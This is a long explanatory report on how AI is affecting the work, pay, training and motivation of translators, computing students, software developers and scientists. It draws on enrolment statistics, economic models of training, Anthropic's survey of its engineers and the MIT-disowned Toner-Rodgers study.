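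In 2025 the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the world's best-known translation schools, announced that it would end its in-person graduate programmes in the summer of 2027. *Is AI Stealing Translators' Rice Bowls?* (Fan, 2026), an article for a Chinese newspaper, reports that many people blamed AI for the decision. But the institute is also ending its programmes in other subjects, such as arms control.

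Language study was shrinking before ChatGPT. According to the Modern Language Association, enrolment in foreign-language courses at American colleges peaked in 2009, a year before the Google Translate app, and had fallen by about 29% by 2021. AI can't have started that decline, though free translation may have prolonged it. Newser's *We May Have to Rethink Foreign Language Classes*, a summary of a 2024 essay, mentions similar declines in other countries and acknowledges that there are probably several causes. A school closing and a few personal accounts aren't enough to separate AI's effect from this longer trend, but comparing enrolment in translation degrees with enrolment in other language degrees, before and after 2022, could do so.

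In *Translation in the Age of AI*, Manning (2026) writes that relatives and friends respond to her master's degree by asking, "Can't a computer do that nowadays?" She still sees hope for newcomers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 6,000 openings a year for translators and interpreters until 2035, nearly all to replace people who leave.

### Who kept their pay and standing

Interpreters have done better than translators so far. A member who does both told CIOL that translation work had dropped significantly, mainly because of AI, while demand for interpreting had changed much less. Interpreters work in real time, often in the same room as a patient or defendant, and most American states require court interpreters to hold a certificate. Median pay in 2025 was $74,320 for employees in government and $60,850 for those in professional services firms.

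Some interpreters have kept their jobs but now work under worse conditions. Thompson (2026), in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, reports heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout at LanguageLine Solutions, an American interpreting company. The Huxiu article estimates that cheap AI subtitles have cut interpreting orders in China by at least a fifth, mainly at small and medium-sized events.

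Translators who specialise in medicine or law can charge for reliability, because a mistake may injure a patient or void a contract. Anna, who runs one of the Chinese firms in the Huxiu article, concentrated on medical work. She now charges up to 8,000 yuan for a full day's interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017, while general translation rates have roughly halved. A person is also better suited than an online tool to confidential meetings. Specialising protects translators only partly, since one of Mao and Zheng's interviewees knew of a pharmaceutical company that was considering replacing its translators.

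Literary translators have kept their standing more clearly than their income. Readers and critics care how a novel sounds, and translators bring their own style to it. Peng Tianyang, the dean of a Beijing translation school, told Fan that no reputable publisher would print a raw machine translation. But publishers are interested in AI-assisted translation, which is cheaper. The Markup's *Are AI Models Advanced Enough to Translate Literature* (2025) reports that the Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning was testing AI to help translate several books into English.

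### Whether cheaper translation makes more work

Supporters of automated translation, such as the company Nuanxed, told The Markup that it would bring readers more books and translators more work. The first claim is easy to believe. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found that eBay's introduction of a translation system for its listings raised exports on the platform by 17.5%. Sellers of second-hand cameras would not have hired translators, so the system probably took little work from translators and created none for them.

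Translators gain from the extra demand only if it reaches them. If a publisher pays half as much per book for post-editing, it must commission twice as many books for translators' total income to recover. Translator jobs held steady for a while. *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), by the job-advert analysis company Lightcast, found no fall in postings for language professionals, and Michigan Public (2024) reported that the expected mass loss of translator jobs had not happened. However, the number of translators in the United States has fallen since.

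In China, machines alone now deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks, and people edit machine output for about another 40%, according to the industry report that Peng cites. Peng thinks the fall in the industry's output in 2025 is less worrying than it looks, because the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. Including those companies might restore the industry's growth figures, but the missing money still went to software companies.

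## Software developers and computing students

AI agents increasingly do the work of software developers. For years computing looked like one of the safer subjects a student could choose, because a four-year degree led to well-paid jobs without a licence or a doctorate. American students have begun to doubt that it is a safe choice. Their doubts show up quickly in enrolment records, because undergraduates can change subject within a year or two of hearing bad news.

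### The fall in enrolment

American computing programmes have been shrinking for two years. In fall 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes, according to *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, a non-profit that collects enrolment records from nearly every American college. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and health subjects at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%, so students were still going to college but choosing other subjects. The figures are preliminary, and the final count comes out in January.

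Press reports of the same data put the two-year decline at 18% for undergraduates and 27% for graduate students. The undergraduate decline has sped up, from 6% or 7% in the first year to about 12% in the second. The graduate figure is harder to reproduce, because the National Student Clearinghouse reported a 14.0% graduate decline in fall 2025, and declines of 14.0% and 10.4% compound to about 23% (0.860 × 0.896 = 0.771). The reports probably cover different sets of colleges.

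MarketWatch (2026) reports the same reversal on large and small campuses. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computing undergraduates rose every year from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555, which is still nearly twice the 2015 number. Carleton College, a small college in Minnesota, has 73 final-year computing majors and 34 in the year below. Students there must declare a major by the end of their second year, so the number choosing computing more than halved between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

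### How much of the fall AI explains

Many college students say that AI affects their plans. In a poll by the Lumina Foundation and Gallup, 14% had thought "a great deal" about changing their field of study because of AI, and another 33% "a fair amount", according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026). The Economic Innovation Group reports that 16% of bachelor's students said they had already changed. But the students weren't asked which fields they moved to, and some may have switched towards AI. The group also found that enrolment in the degrees most exposed to AI was 8% higher last year than in 2017, despite the drop in computing.

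Restrictions on student visas explain part of the decline in graduate enrollment. Michigan Public reported in January that the number of international graduate students had grown by about 50% over several years before federal policies disrupted visas and cancelled research funding. In spring 2026, that number was 4.3% lower than a year earlier, and 9.2% lower at public four-year institutions, according to the National Student Clearinghouse (2026). Across science, engineering and health, the number of first-time, full-time graduate students fell by about 10% from 2024 to 2025, according to National Science Foundation figures reported in Quinn's *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (2026). The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions new limits on federal loans for graduate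 study.

Visas explain much less of the undergraduate decline. In spring 2026, the number of international undergraduates rose by 3.9%, while undergraduate computing enrollment at four-year colleges fell by 8.4%. The 3.9% covers all subjects, so some international students may also have avoided computing, but a shortage of visas would have reduced their total number too.

The hiring slump is a stronger rival explanation. Technology firms began cutting back in 2022. Students usually take a few years to react, because they first have to see how older friends fare after graduating. A slump in 2022 and 2023 would therefore reduce computing enrolment from about 2024, which is when the decline began in some places. Kowatek's *The great computer science exodus (and where students are going instead)*, a blog post that draws on reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that computing enrolment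 at the University of California fell by 3% in 2024 and 6% the next year. AI agents could not yet finish long programming tasks on their own in 2024, so they are unlikely to have started the decline.

Those were the University of California's first falls in computing enrolment since the dot-com crash of 2000, when investors abandoned internet companies and many programmers lost their jobs. Computing's share of college enrolment did not begin its long rise until the mid-2000s, according to *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (Light, 2026). A collapse in technology hiring can therefore drive students away for several years without any influence from AI. A boom followed the earlier collapse, as the cobweb model predicts. Whether one follows the current collapse depends on whether employers will want as many beginners when the next shortage arrives.

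Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, measured directly whether students avoid subjects whose tasks AI can do. He used course descriptions and class sizes from 1,019 American colleges. Light extracted the tasks that each course teaches, such as "analyze data" or "write essays", and scored how far language models can do them. He then compared fields more and less exposed to AI within the same college, before and after ChatGPT's release. Enrolment in the two groups moved together before the release. By 2025–26, enrolment was about 1.5% lower for each standard deviation of extra exposure.

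This effect, 1.5% per standard deviation of exposure, is small. According to the Economic Innovation Group, computing enrolment fell by 8% between 2024 and 2025. Exposure alone could produce an 8% gap only if computing were more than five standard deviations more exposed than the average subject, and Light's exposure scores for most subjects are close together. Part of the 1.5% also comes from a move away from English that began long before ChatGPT. AI could instead have attracted students to exposed subjects by making the coursework easier, so the direction of the effect was not obvious in advance.

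*College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a sharper response, found by economists at Goldman Sachs. They looked up where recent graduates of more than 180 majors work and scored each major for the risk that AI will displace those workers. In 2025–26, computer science and computer programming each lost more than 10% of their students, while health and engineering gained about 3% on average. The economists found no link between risk and enrolment before 2024–25. The risk of losing a job is closer to what worries students than what AI can do in class, which Light measured.

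Engineering and business are also highly exposed to AI, yet enrolment in both grew, so the decline in computing must have a cause specific to the field. It could be the slump in technology hiring, or it could be that AI became able to program before it could do other office work. The enrolment data can't separate the two, and seeing last year's graduates without jobs could deter students in either case. Among graduate students, AI is probably a smaller cause of the decline than visas and money. Among undergraduates, it probably accounts for a good part of the decline, both directly and by making first jobs scarcer, but none of these studies estimates how much.

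*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?*, a survey of students published in October 2025, found that generative AI had very little influence on whether high-school students chose computing. That was a year before the steepest fall, so attitudes may have changed since. A planned experiment could give firmer evidence. In *Adapting to AI*, Chuan et al. (2026) plan to tell some undergraduates at a large state university how generative AI has changed various occupations, give others unrelated information, and then use university records to track which majors both groups choose.

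### How beginners pay for their training

The payroll records show that first jobs are scarce for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. A student who gives up computing for nursing may lose very little, but the scarcity also affects the profession, because beginners' jobs are also how it trains its experts.

The economist Gary Becker asked why firms would pay to teach skills that are useful everywhere when a rival can hire the worker as soon as the training ends. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano on Silicon Continent, gives the usual answer that trainees pay for their training through the work they do while learning. A law firm can bill a first-year lawyer's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour, and a junior developer can similarly cover training costs by fixing small bugs. AI now does much of this simple work, so beginners are losing the work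 that paid for their training.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) presents a theory of when training survives AI. In the model, trainees have no money to pay for lessons and can't credibly promise to pay later. AI has two effects, as Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains. It raises the floor, the level a trainee must reach before she is more useful than the machine, and it raises the ceiling, the value of what a fully trained person can do with AI's help. If a fully trained worker produces more than e (about 2.718) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to beat AI, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI.

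A simplified calculation, with invented figures, shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained developer produces 100 a year (in thousands), the interest rate is 20%, and a trainee hands all her output to the firm. She could leave at any time and live on what she already knows. To keep her, the firm teaches her gradually, so that her output grows at 20% a year until it reaches 100. Longer training gives the firm more years of her work, but she then has to start from a lower level. In today's money, the firm gains

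gain = T × V × e^(−rT)

where T is the years of training, V the output of a trained developer and r the interest rate. The gain is largest when T = 1/r, here five years. The firm teaches her enough at the outset to produce V/e, about 37, and passes on the rest over those five years.

If AI can do everything that a worker producing A could do, a trainee who produces less than A is no use to the firm, so her training has to start at A. Nothing changes if A is less than 37, or equivalently if V/A is greater than e. If A is higher, training is shorter and the firm usually gains less.

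| Output of a trained developer (V) | Level AI reaches alone (A) | Ratio (V/A) | Years of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 3.33 | 5.0 | 184 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.00 | 3.5 | 173 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 89 |
| 200 | 80 | 2.50 | 4.6 | 367 |

If a trainee costs the firm 150 in senior developers' time, the firm still hires when AI reaches 50 but stops when it reaches 80. If AI also doubles what a trained developer can produce, hiring is more profitable than it was before AI, even though the ratio is only 2.5. Training always stays profitable when the ratio is above e, but may not when it is lower.

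In software, AI agents that finish whole tasks raise the level a beginner has to reach, and a senior developer who directs several agents can produce much more than before. Companies could in principle measure the ratio between the two, but they would have to measure it again with every new model.

Rayo suggests several remedies. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, but the problem arose because such promises can't be enforced. Governments could pay for training with grants or loans. Universities could teach general principles thoroughly enough that graduates start work already more useful than AI alone, though AI will improve during the four years of the degree. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes that firms reserve some of the work AI can't yet do for juniors, who would do it without help, though the firm's current work would suffer somewhat. The paper also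 describes a study in which a tool withheld solutions and made students work through problems themselves. The students did far better while they had the tool and no worse once they lost it, so firms may be able to let juniors use AI without giving up their training.

Employers' stated expectations are more optimistic than the theory. In a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, McKinsey found that those expecting AI to increase entry-level hiring that year outnumbered those expecting a decrease by nearly three to one. But a third of employers also said that AI had already reduced the basic tasks juniors learn from, and payroll records suggest the opposite of the hiring forecast.

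### Who beginners learn from

Training can deteriorate even if every beginner finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend the first half of their working lives as novices and the second half as experts. A novice picks up tacit knowledge by working for one expert and later becomes exactly as good as that expert. Good experts take on several novices each, so the best methods spread.

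Suppose an excellent developer, with a skill of 10, needs four novices to run a project. AI does half of their tasks, so she needs only two. The other two go to a developer with a skill of 6, who previously couldn't hire anyone profitably. The economy now completes two projects instead of one, and all four novices have jobs. But the next generation of experts has an average skill of 8 instead of 10, and its own novices will start from that lower level. Output rises immediately but then grows more slowly.

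The novices who were moved would pay to stay with the better developer, because their future earnings depend on it. But they have no savings, and no bank will lend against skills they haven't yet acquired. The most they can offer is to work for free, and AI has made that work less valuable. So the better developer has no reason to keep them, although society would be better off if she did.

The outcome changes if AI also saves the best experts a lot of time on supervision. If the excellent developer can now run three projects at a time, with two novices on each, she trains six people instead of four, and skill spreads faster than before. New kinds of task that need novices have a similar effect. Enrique Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of good mentors better than a faster spread of skill. That evidence is indirect, consisting of the fall in junior hiring and anecdotal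 reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Nobody has followed these graduates to see whether they learn less. The assumption that a novice ends up exactly as skilled as her mentor is also strong, since a gifted junior may overtake a mediocre boss.

### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

Developers who already have jobs are less likely to be shut out, but their work is changing. One of the most detailed accounts comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and so has an interest in the findings. In December 2025 it published a study of its own staff that combined a survey of 132 engineers, 53 in-depth interviews and records of how employees used Claude Code, its programming assistant. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, summarises the results as higher productivity together with worries about losing skills and jobs.

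Respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. Both figures were more than double what they recalled from a year earlier. About a quarter of their work with Claude was work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as small improvements that had never been worth the time. Yet more than half said they could hand over at most a fifth of their work completely and had to check and steer the rest.

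The survey's design and its respondents are both reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for respondents' names, so employees were not anonymous when they told their employer how useful its main product was. It also asks them to recall how much they used AI 12 months earlier, in bands of 20 percentage points. People who chose to work at an AI company are also more likely than most developers to enjoy using AI. All of this makes favourable answers more likely, so the unfavourable ones deserve more weight.

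Many of the worries were about skill. Engineers who stop writing code lose practice at it, and they need that skill to notice when Claude's code is wrong. Some worried that they would become less able to supervise the tool as it improved. Mentoring also suffered, because junior staff took questions to Claude that they used to ask colleagues. Claude was often faster for them, but some senior engineers missed being asked. This is Ide's problem inside a single firm, because a junior engineer can sit near an excellent one and learn little if she has no reason to ask questions. One engineer, quoted in the headline of Shibu's article, described coming to work "to put myself out of a job".

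These interviews took place before the much stronger agents of 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) launched a wider survey that asks Claude users, rather than its staff, how AI is changing their work and the opportunities open to them. It therefore doesn't repeat the earlier study, and it probably misses developers who dislike AI enough to avoid it.

### Building things and writing code

Engineers interviewed at Anthropic also reacted to AI differently depending on what they had liked about programming. Some found that they had never cared much for writing code itself. They liked having a working program, and with AI they could produce more of them and attempt projects outside their speciality. Others missed the concentration of working through a problem line by line. One, who had programmed for 25 years, considered being good at it a core part of their job satisfaction.

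AI improved the work for engineers who like building things and spoiled it for those who value the craft, even when they had the same salary and job title. In terms of self-determination theory, the builders keep their autonomy, since they still decide what to make, and may feel more competent because they can make more. Those who value the craft lose the activity that made them feel competent, like translators who correct machine drafts. The closing in October of decomp.dev, a site for hobbyists who reconstruct the code of old video games, suggests that unpaid programmers feel the difference too.

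Employers may lose careful reviewers if developers who enjoy understanding code in detail leave. These developers are probably more willing than most to read an AI agent's work closely, and a firm that hands most of its programming to agents needs people who will do that. The loss would not appear in productivity figures until something broke.

New entrants may increasingly be people who like building things. The National Student Clearinghouse found in its fall 2025 data that students were staying in science and technology overall but moving towards applied, data-focused and health-related programmes. San Diego was the only University of California campus to escape the decline in computing, and it had just added a major in AI. Fortune (2026) describes a psychology student at Virginia Commonwealth University with no coding background who is taking a minor in AI because she hopes it will help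 her stand out when she applies to graduate school. Students like her will be able to make software without enrolling in computer science, so some of the fall in computing enrolment may reflect a change in where people learn to build programs.

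## Scientists who work with AI

Scientists read, think up hypotheses, run experiments, analyse data and write papers, and few of them enjoy all of these equally. AI can help with each activity, so its effect on their enjoyment should depend on which ones it takes over. In May 2025, a university disavowed a paper by one of its own researchers that economists had, for a few months, considered unusually good evidence on this question. The paper reported an experiment with more than 1,000 scientists at one company.

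### The experiment that MIT disowned

Aidan Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, described a randomised trial at a large, unnamed American company. He was a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the paper, the company gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering materials. A scientist would specify the properties a new material should have, the tool would propose recipes for suitable compounds, and the scientist would choose which ones to make and test. The company supposedly gave the tool to its research teams in three waves from May 2022, in random order, so that teams with the tool could be compared with teams still waiting for it.

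Toner-Rodgers claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and built 17% more product prototypes. The top tenth of scientists supposedly raised their output by 81%, while the bottom third gained very little. The share of time scientists spent thinking up compounds fell from nearly half to less than 16%, and they spent much more time judging the tool's suggestions. In a survey, 82% supposedly said they were less satisfied with their work, mainly because it required less creativity and underused their skills.

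MIT has no confidence in the paper's data, so these figures are not evidence for or against the claims that AI speeds up discovery or makes scientists unhappy.

Economists had reasons to be impressed by the paper. It seemed to use random assignment, which is the best way to separate a tool's effect from differences between the people who use it, and which companies rarely allow. It also seemed to follow each discovery from the first idea to the prototype. Its results surprised both of the MIT professors who championed it. David Autor hopes that AI will let more people do expert work, and Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, doubts that it will do much for productivity. Large gains that went mainly to the best scientists fit neither view, which made the findings look genuine. In the Wall Street Journal article *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*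 (Lahart, 2024), Acemoglu called the research "fantastic" and Autor said "I was floored".

The paper also appeared to confirm the theory that human judgement becomes more valuable when machines lower the price of prediction. People more readily believe a result that fits a respected theory, and fewer feel a need to check it. Dugan and Lahart, in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, add that the department relied on trust and that economists were desperate for data on AI. Within weeks of the paper's appearance, a witness cited it to Congress and the journal *Nature* highlighted it.

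The first serious doubts came from outside economics. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, thought the tool seemed too advanced for its supposed date. He knew of only two American materials companies that employed so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and he couldn't see why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025 he wrote to Autor and Acemoglu. At the end of that month Corning filed a complaint over the internet address corningresearch.com with the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, which found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Whoever controlled the address could have sent emails that seemed to come from Corning. In February the two professors took the case to MIT's committee on discipline.

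MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Student privacy rules prevent MIT from publishing the outcome of its review, but it said that the author had left the university. MIT also asked the open archive that hosted the paper to withdraw it, which only an author can normally do. The archive later removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics approval, according to an editor's note on *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), an Atlantic podcast episode about the findings.

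Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the company's data were genuine and that he had faked only the agreement to use them, after the company tried to pull out. Corning and 3M both told the Wall Street Journal that they had neither run such an experiment nor shared data with him. The newspaper also found that the number of research teams fell from 421 in the paper's April 2024 draft to 221 in its September draft, and that the share of idea generation done by AI fell from more than three-quarters to 57%.

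Specialists could have found problems in the published text. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by someone trained in materials science, points out that even the largest companies assign only a small fraction of their researchers to discovering materials. The published paper also measured how new each compound was on a single scale, although metal alloys and polymers differ too much in structure for that. And nearly every result was clear, positive and statistically significant.

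Real experiments seldom produce such clean results. If a study runs ten independent tests for effects that all exist, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting its effect, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A sample of 1,018 people would make each test more likely to succeed, so clean results don't prove a problem by themselves, but they are a reason to check the data more closely. The blogger suspects that some materials scientist realized early that the paper wasn't credible but had no quick way to tell the economists who were discussing it.

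### Whether people still cite it

Autor and Acemoglu said they went public because the paper was influencing forecasts about AI and science even though no journal had published it. Stanford's *Aidan Toner-Rodgers*, an entry in a list of misconduct cases, names the Congressional Research Service and the European Central Bank among the bodies that referred to it. Their documents date from 27 March and 1 April 2025, when MIT was already investigating in confidence, so neither body had any way of knowing about the investigation. Both documents predate MIT's disowning of the paper, so they don't show whether people kept citing it afterwards.

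Evidence on other discredited papers suggests that some did. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examines a random sample of 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. A database of scholarly works contained 397 of them, and 212 of those (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had only one such citation, and one paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 total. The researchers could confirm how the citing authors used the retracted work in only 24 cases. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the results.

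Toner-Rodgers's paper got much more publicity than most retracted papers, which should discourage citations. But no journal ever published it, so reference databases have no retraction notice to pick up. The claim about job satisfaction may last longest, because it is easy to remember and to repeat without naming the source. Any report that four-fifths of scientists became unhappier after getting AI is worth tracing to its source.

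### Motivation after the AI has gone

The best experimental evidence on AI and motivation comes from people who were not scientists. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) describes four online experiments with about 3,500 participants. Some participants did a first task with a chatbot and others did it unaided. Everyone then did a different task alone. The tasks were typical office work, such as writing a short post or an email, or coming up with ideas.

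The chatbot improved people's work on the first task, but those who had used it did no better on the second task than those who hadn't. When they moved on to the second task, which they did without AI, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, according to the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*. An 11% drop would take a motivation rating of 5 out of 7 to about 4.5.

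The experiments only partly fit self-determination theory, which would predict that AI reduces motivation by taking away autonomy. Participants felt less in control while they worked with the chatbot, but they regained their sense of control on the second task, which is when their motivation dropped. Something else must have made that task less appealing. One possibility is that writing an email from scratch seems slow and dull after watching a chatbot produce one in seconds. Another is that people who let the chatbot do the demanding part never became absorbed in the work, and carried that detachment into the next task.

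The two explanations have different consequences for scientists. If contrast is the cause, researchers might be content while AI helps them and lose interest only in the parts they still have to do alone. Those parts tend to be the hardest, and many people became scientists to do them. If detachment is the cause, the AI-assisted work is itself less absorbing, and a researcher who uses AI for everything would be no better off.

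There are strong reasons not to apply the percentages to laboratories. Participants recruited online for a few minutes' work have little attachment to the task, whereas Stern's biologists gave up salary to do science they cared about. Scientists might have more motivation to lose, or they might care enough about the answer that reaching it faster makes them happier. The four experiments support one another, but the same team ran all of them on similar participants. A convincing replication would come from another team and follow researchers for months as they work on their own projects.

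*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes a small group of climate scientists who wrote a scientific assessment with an AI assistant and then answered a survey. The survey percentages imply that 13 people replied. Eight said the assistant reduced the mental effort, and four said the assistant increased it. Four agreed that the AI's first draft had anchored their thinking, three disagreed and the rest were neutral. Nobody fully trusted the assistant, and the scientists wrote most of the final text themselves.

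Tired researchers may welcome AI that reduces the effort their work takes, but those who like hard problems may enjoy their work less. Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that some people approach their work like sculptors, who shape the material directly, and others like miners, who sift through material for something valuable. AI can produce endless material to sift, which suits the miners, but it leaves the sculptors choosing between shapes they did not make. It is not known which approach is more common among scientists.

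### More ideas than anyone can test

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The researchers worked at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that when some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

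Seven hours is 14% of a 50-hour week. The Danish office workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's study reported saving about 3% of their hours. A larger saving is plausible for scientists, because they write and program a great deal, which AI does well, and the tools had improved considerably by 2026. But the seven hours is the scientists' own estimate, which may leave out time spent correcting AI's output, and Google sells AI. Optimism is less likely to distort the answers about backlogs, because a longer list of untested ideas is not obviously a success.

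AI can speed up a laboratory's work and still lengthen its backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory thinks of five hypotheses worth testing each month and has time to test four, so its backlog grows by one a month. AI then doubles the number of good hypotheses to ten and speeds up the analysis enough for the laboratory to test five. The laboratory now tests 25% more hypotheses, but its backlog grows by five a month, and the share it ever tests falls from 80% to 50%.

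A scientist could find AI that generates hypotheses exciting or dispiriting. Those who love running experiments would have plenty of good ones to run, while those who most enjoy having ideas may find that ideas are no longer scarce and that colleagues value the people who can test them. In economic terms, AI would then be a substitute for thinking up hypotheses and a complement to testing them. Laboratories short of testing capacity would also need to hire people who can run equipment and judge results. These effects would last only until machines can do the testing as well.

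The pattern resembles the one Toner-Rodgers described, in which scientists stopped inventing materials and spent their time judging the AI's suggestions. The resemblance doesn't make that paper credible, because a forger who knows the field will make up plausible results, and some of them may turn out to be right.

Part of the testing is checking the AI's own work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a field experiment in which consultants using a language model finished 12% more tasks, 25% faster and at about 30% higher quality, when the tasks were within the model's abilities. On a task just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it. Models have improved since then, but research constantly produces questions that nobody has answered before, and plausible mistakes are hardest to spot in the answers to those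 questions.

Tankelevitch and colleagues report that experts in research and journalism are keen to give AI routine tasks but hesitate to give it analysis and decisions. Students with a weaker grasp of a subject ask vaguer questions and follow the AI down more dead ends, so a young scientist may gain less from the same tool than an experienced one.

### Publications, promotion and narrower topics

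Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared scientists who had used AI in their research with other scientists in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*. They used a language model to search about 41 million natural science papers for those whose authors had used AI. The data go back to well before chatbots, so much of this AI is specialised software that its users trained on scientific data.

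*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) repeats the main findings that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier than scientists who did not. The first two figures work out at about 60% more citations per paper (4.84 / 3.02 = 1.60).

Scientists chose whether to use AI, so the higher output of those who did is not necessarily a reason for a young researcher to start at once. Early adopters were probably more ambitious or better funded than average, with better access to data and computers, and such people tend to publish more anyway. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's output, and that 20 of 100 scientists publish six papers a year while the other 80 publish one. If 16 of the prolific scientists and 12 of the others adopt AI, the adopters will average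 about 3.9 papers a year and the non-adopters about 1.3.

| | Scientists | Papers a year | Papers per scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 16 prolific, 12 others | 108 | 3.86 |
| Do not use AI | 4 prolific, 68 others | 92 | 1.28 |

In this example, the AI users publish 3.02 times as much as the rest, even though AI has no effect on their output. The ratio alone is therefore not enough to tell how much of the advantage comes from AI. The same is true of promotion, where ambition probably matters even more. In reality, AI probably has some effect, since it would be strange if tools that save people hours a week had none.

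Comparing papers instead of people only partly solves this problem. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found that in nearly every field, AI-based papers were more likely than other papers to receive at least seven citations. The exceptions were four fields in the physical and engineering sciences. Part of the gap may reflect fashion, because papers on a popular method attract citations from others who use it.

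Even a real advantage would shrink as AI spreads, because scientists compete for a limited number of senior university posts. If every scientist used AI equally well, they could not all lead a project 1.37 years sooner, and they would all need more papers to be noticed. The advantage that Hao and colleagues measured comes partly from having AI when others do not, and nearly half of the scientists in the Codreanu survey now use it daily.

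Hao and colleagues also found that AI adoption shrank the range of topics that scientists collectively study by 4.63% and reduced their engagement with one another's work by 22%. Researchers who use AI move towards areas with plenty of data, because the tools work best there. Each of them may be making a sensible career choice, but together they neglect other questions. Go professionals similarly converged on the same corner openings, but they can still vary their play on the rest of the board, whereas a scientist's choice of topic determines much of the work that follows.

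The narrowing would matter most to people who went into science for a particular question. Someone who wants to study a rare disease or a little-known language, with hardly any data, may see colleagues in data-rich fields publish faster and win the jobs. Using AI to write papers might not remove that disadvantage. However, the 4.63% contraction is modest, and it does not measure how many scientists changed topic against their wishes. The drop in engagement also comes from publication records, so it is weak evidence of whether scientists talk to each other less in person.

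### What early-career researchers say

The Harbingers project has interviewed early-career researchers for about ten years, mainly about how they publish and communicate their work. In 2025 its interviewers spoke to more than 60 of them in six countries. They asked over 50 questions, none directly about job security, so what they learned about careers came from remarks people made while answering other questions. According to *Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026), the overall picture was one of huge potential and serious challenges.

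Volunteered remarks have an advantage over survey answers because no question prompted the worry. But they make it hard to tell how many researchers worry about jobs, since someone who never mentioned jobs may still have been anxious about them. The interviewers also used a convenience sample, and the project presents its findings as a guide for a larger study. The autumn 2026 survey of young mathematicians is more useful on this point because it included direct questions about careers.

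The project also used an AI tool, Google's NotebookLM, for the first analysis of the transcripts. All the interviewers checked its report and thought it highly plausible. They found the tool good at picking out themes but less able to show how people differed, and it failed to identify interesting or unusual cases. Many interviewers would say they enjoy finding unusual cases, so they may not mind still doing that themselves.

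Early-career researchers seem to like AI best for the labour of writing, and some software developers felt the same about writing code. *Authors, wordsmiths and ghostwriters* (Clark, Nicholas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the project, found that researchers were attracted largely by automating "wordsmithing" and worried mainly about authenticity, especially plagiarism. Scientists who see writing as a chore that comes after the research gain time by handing it over, but those who work out what they think while they write would be handing over part of the research.

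The last two rounds of interviews covered more than 150 early career researchers in eight countries, including China, Russia, Spain and the United States. *Are AI-empowered early career researchers proving to be the harbingers of change?* (2026) reports that they were among the first to try AI, but that universities held them back from changing how research is done by judging them on publication and citation counts. Researchers in their twenties used AI more, and more strategically, to work efficiently and advance their careers. The project's next phase will focus on them.

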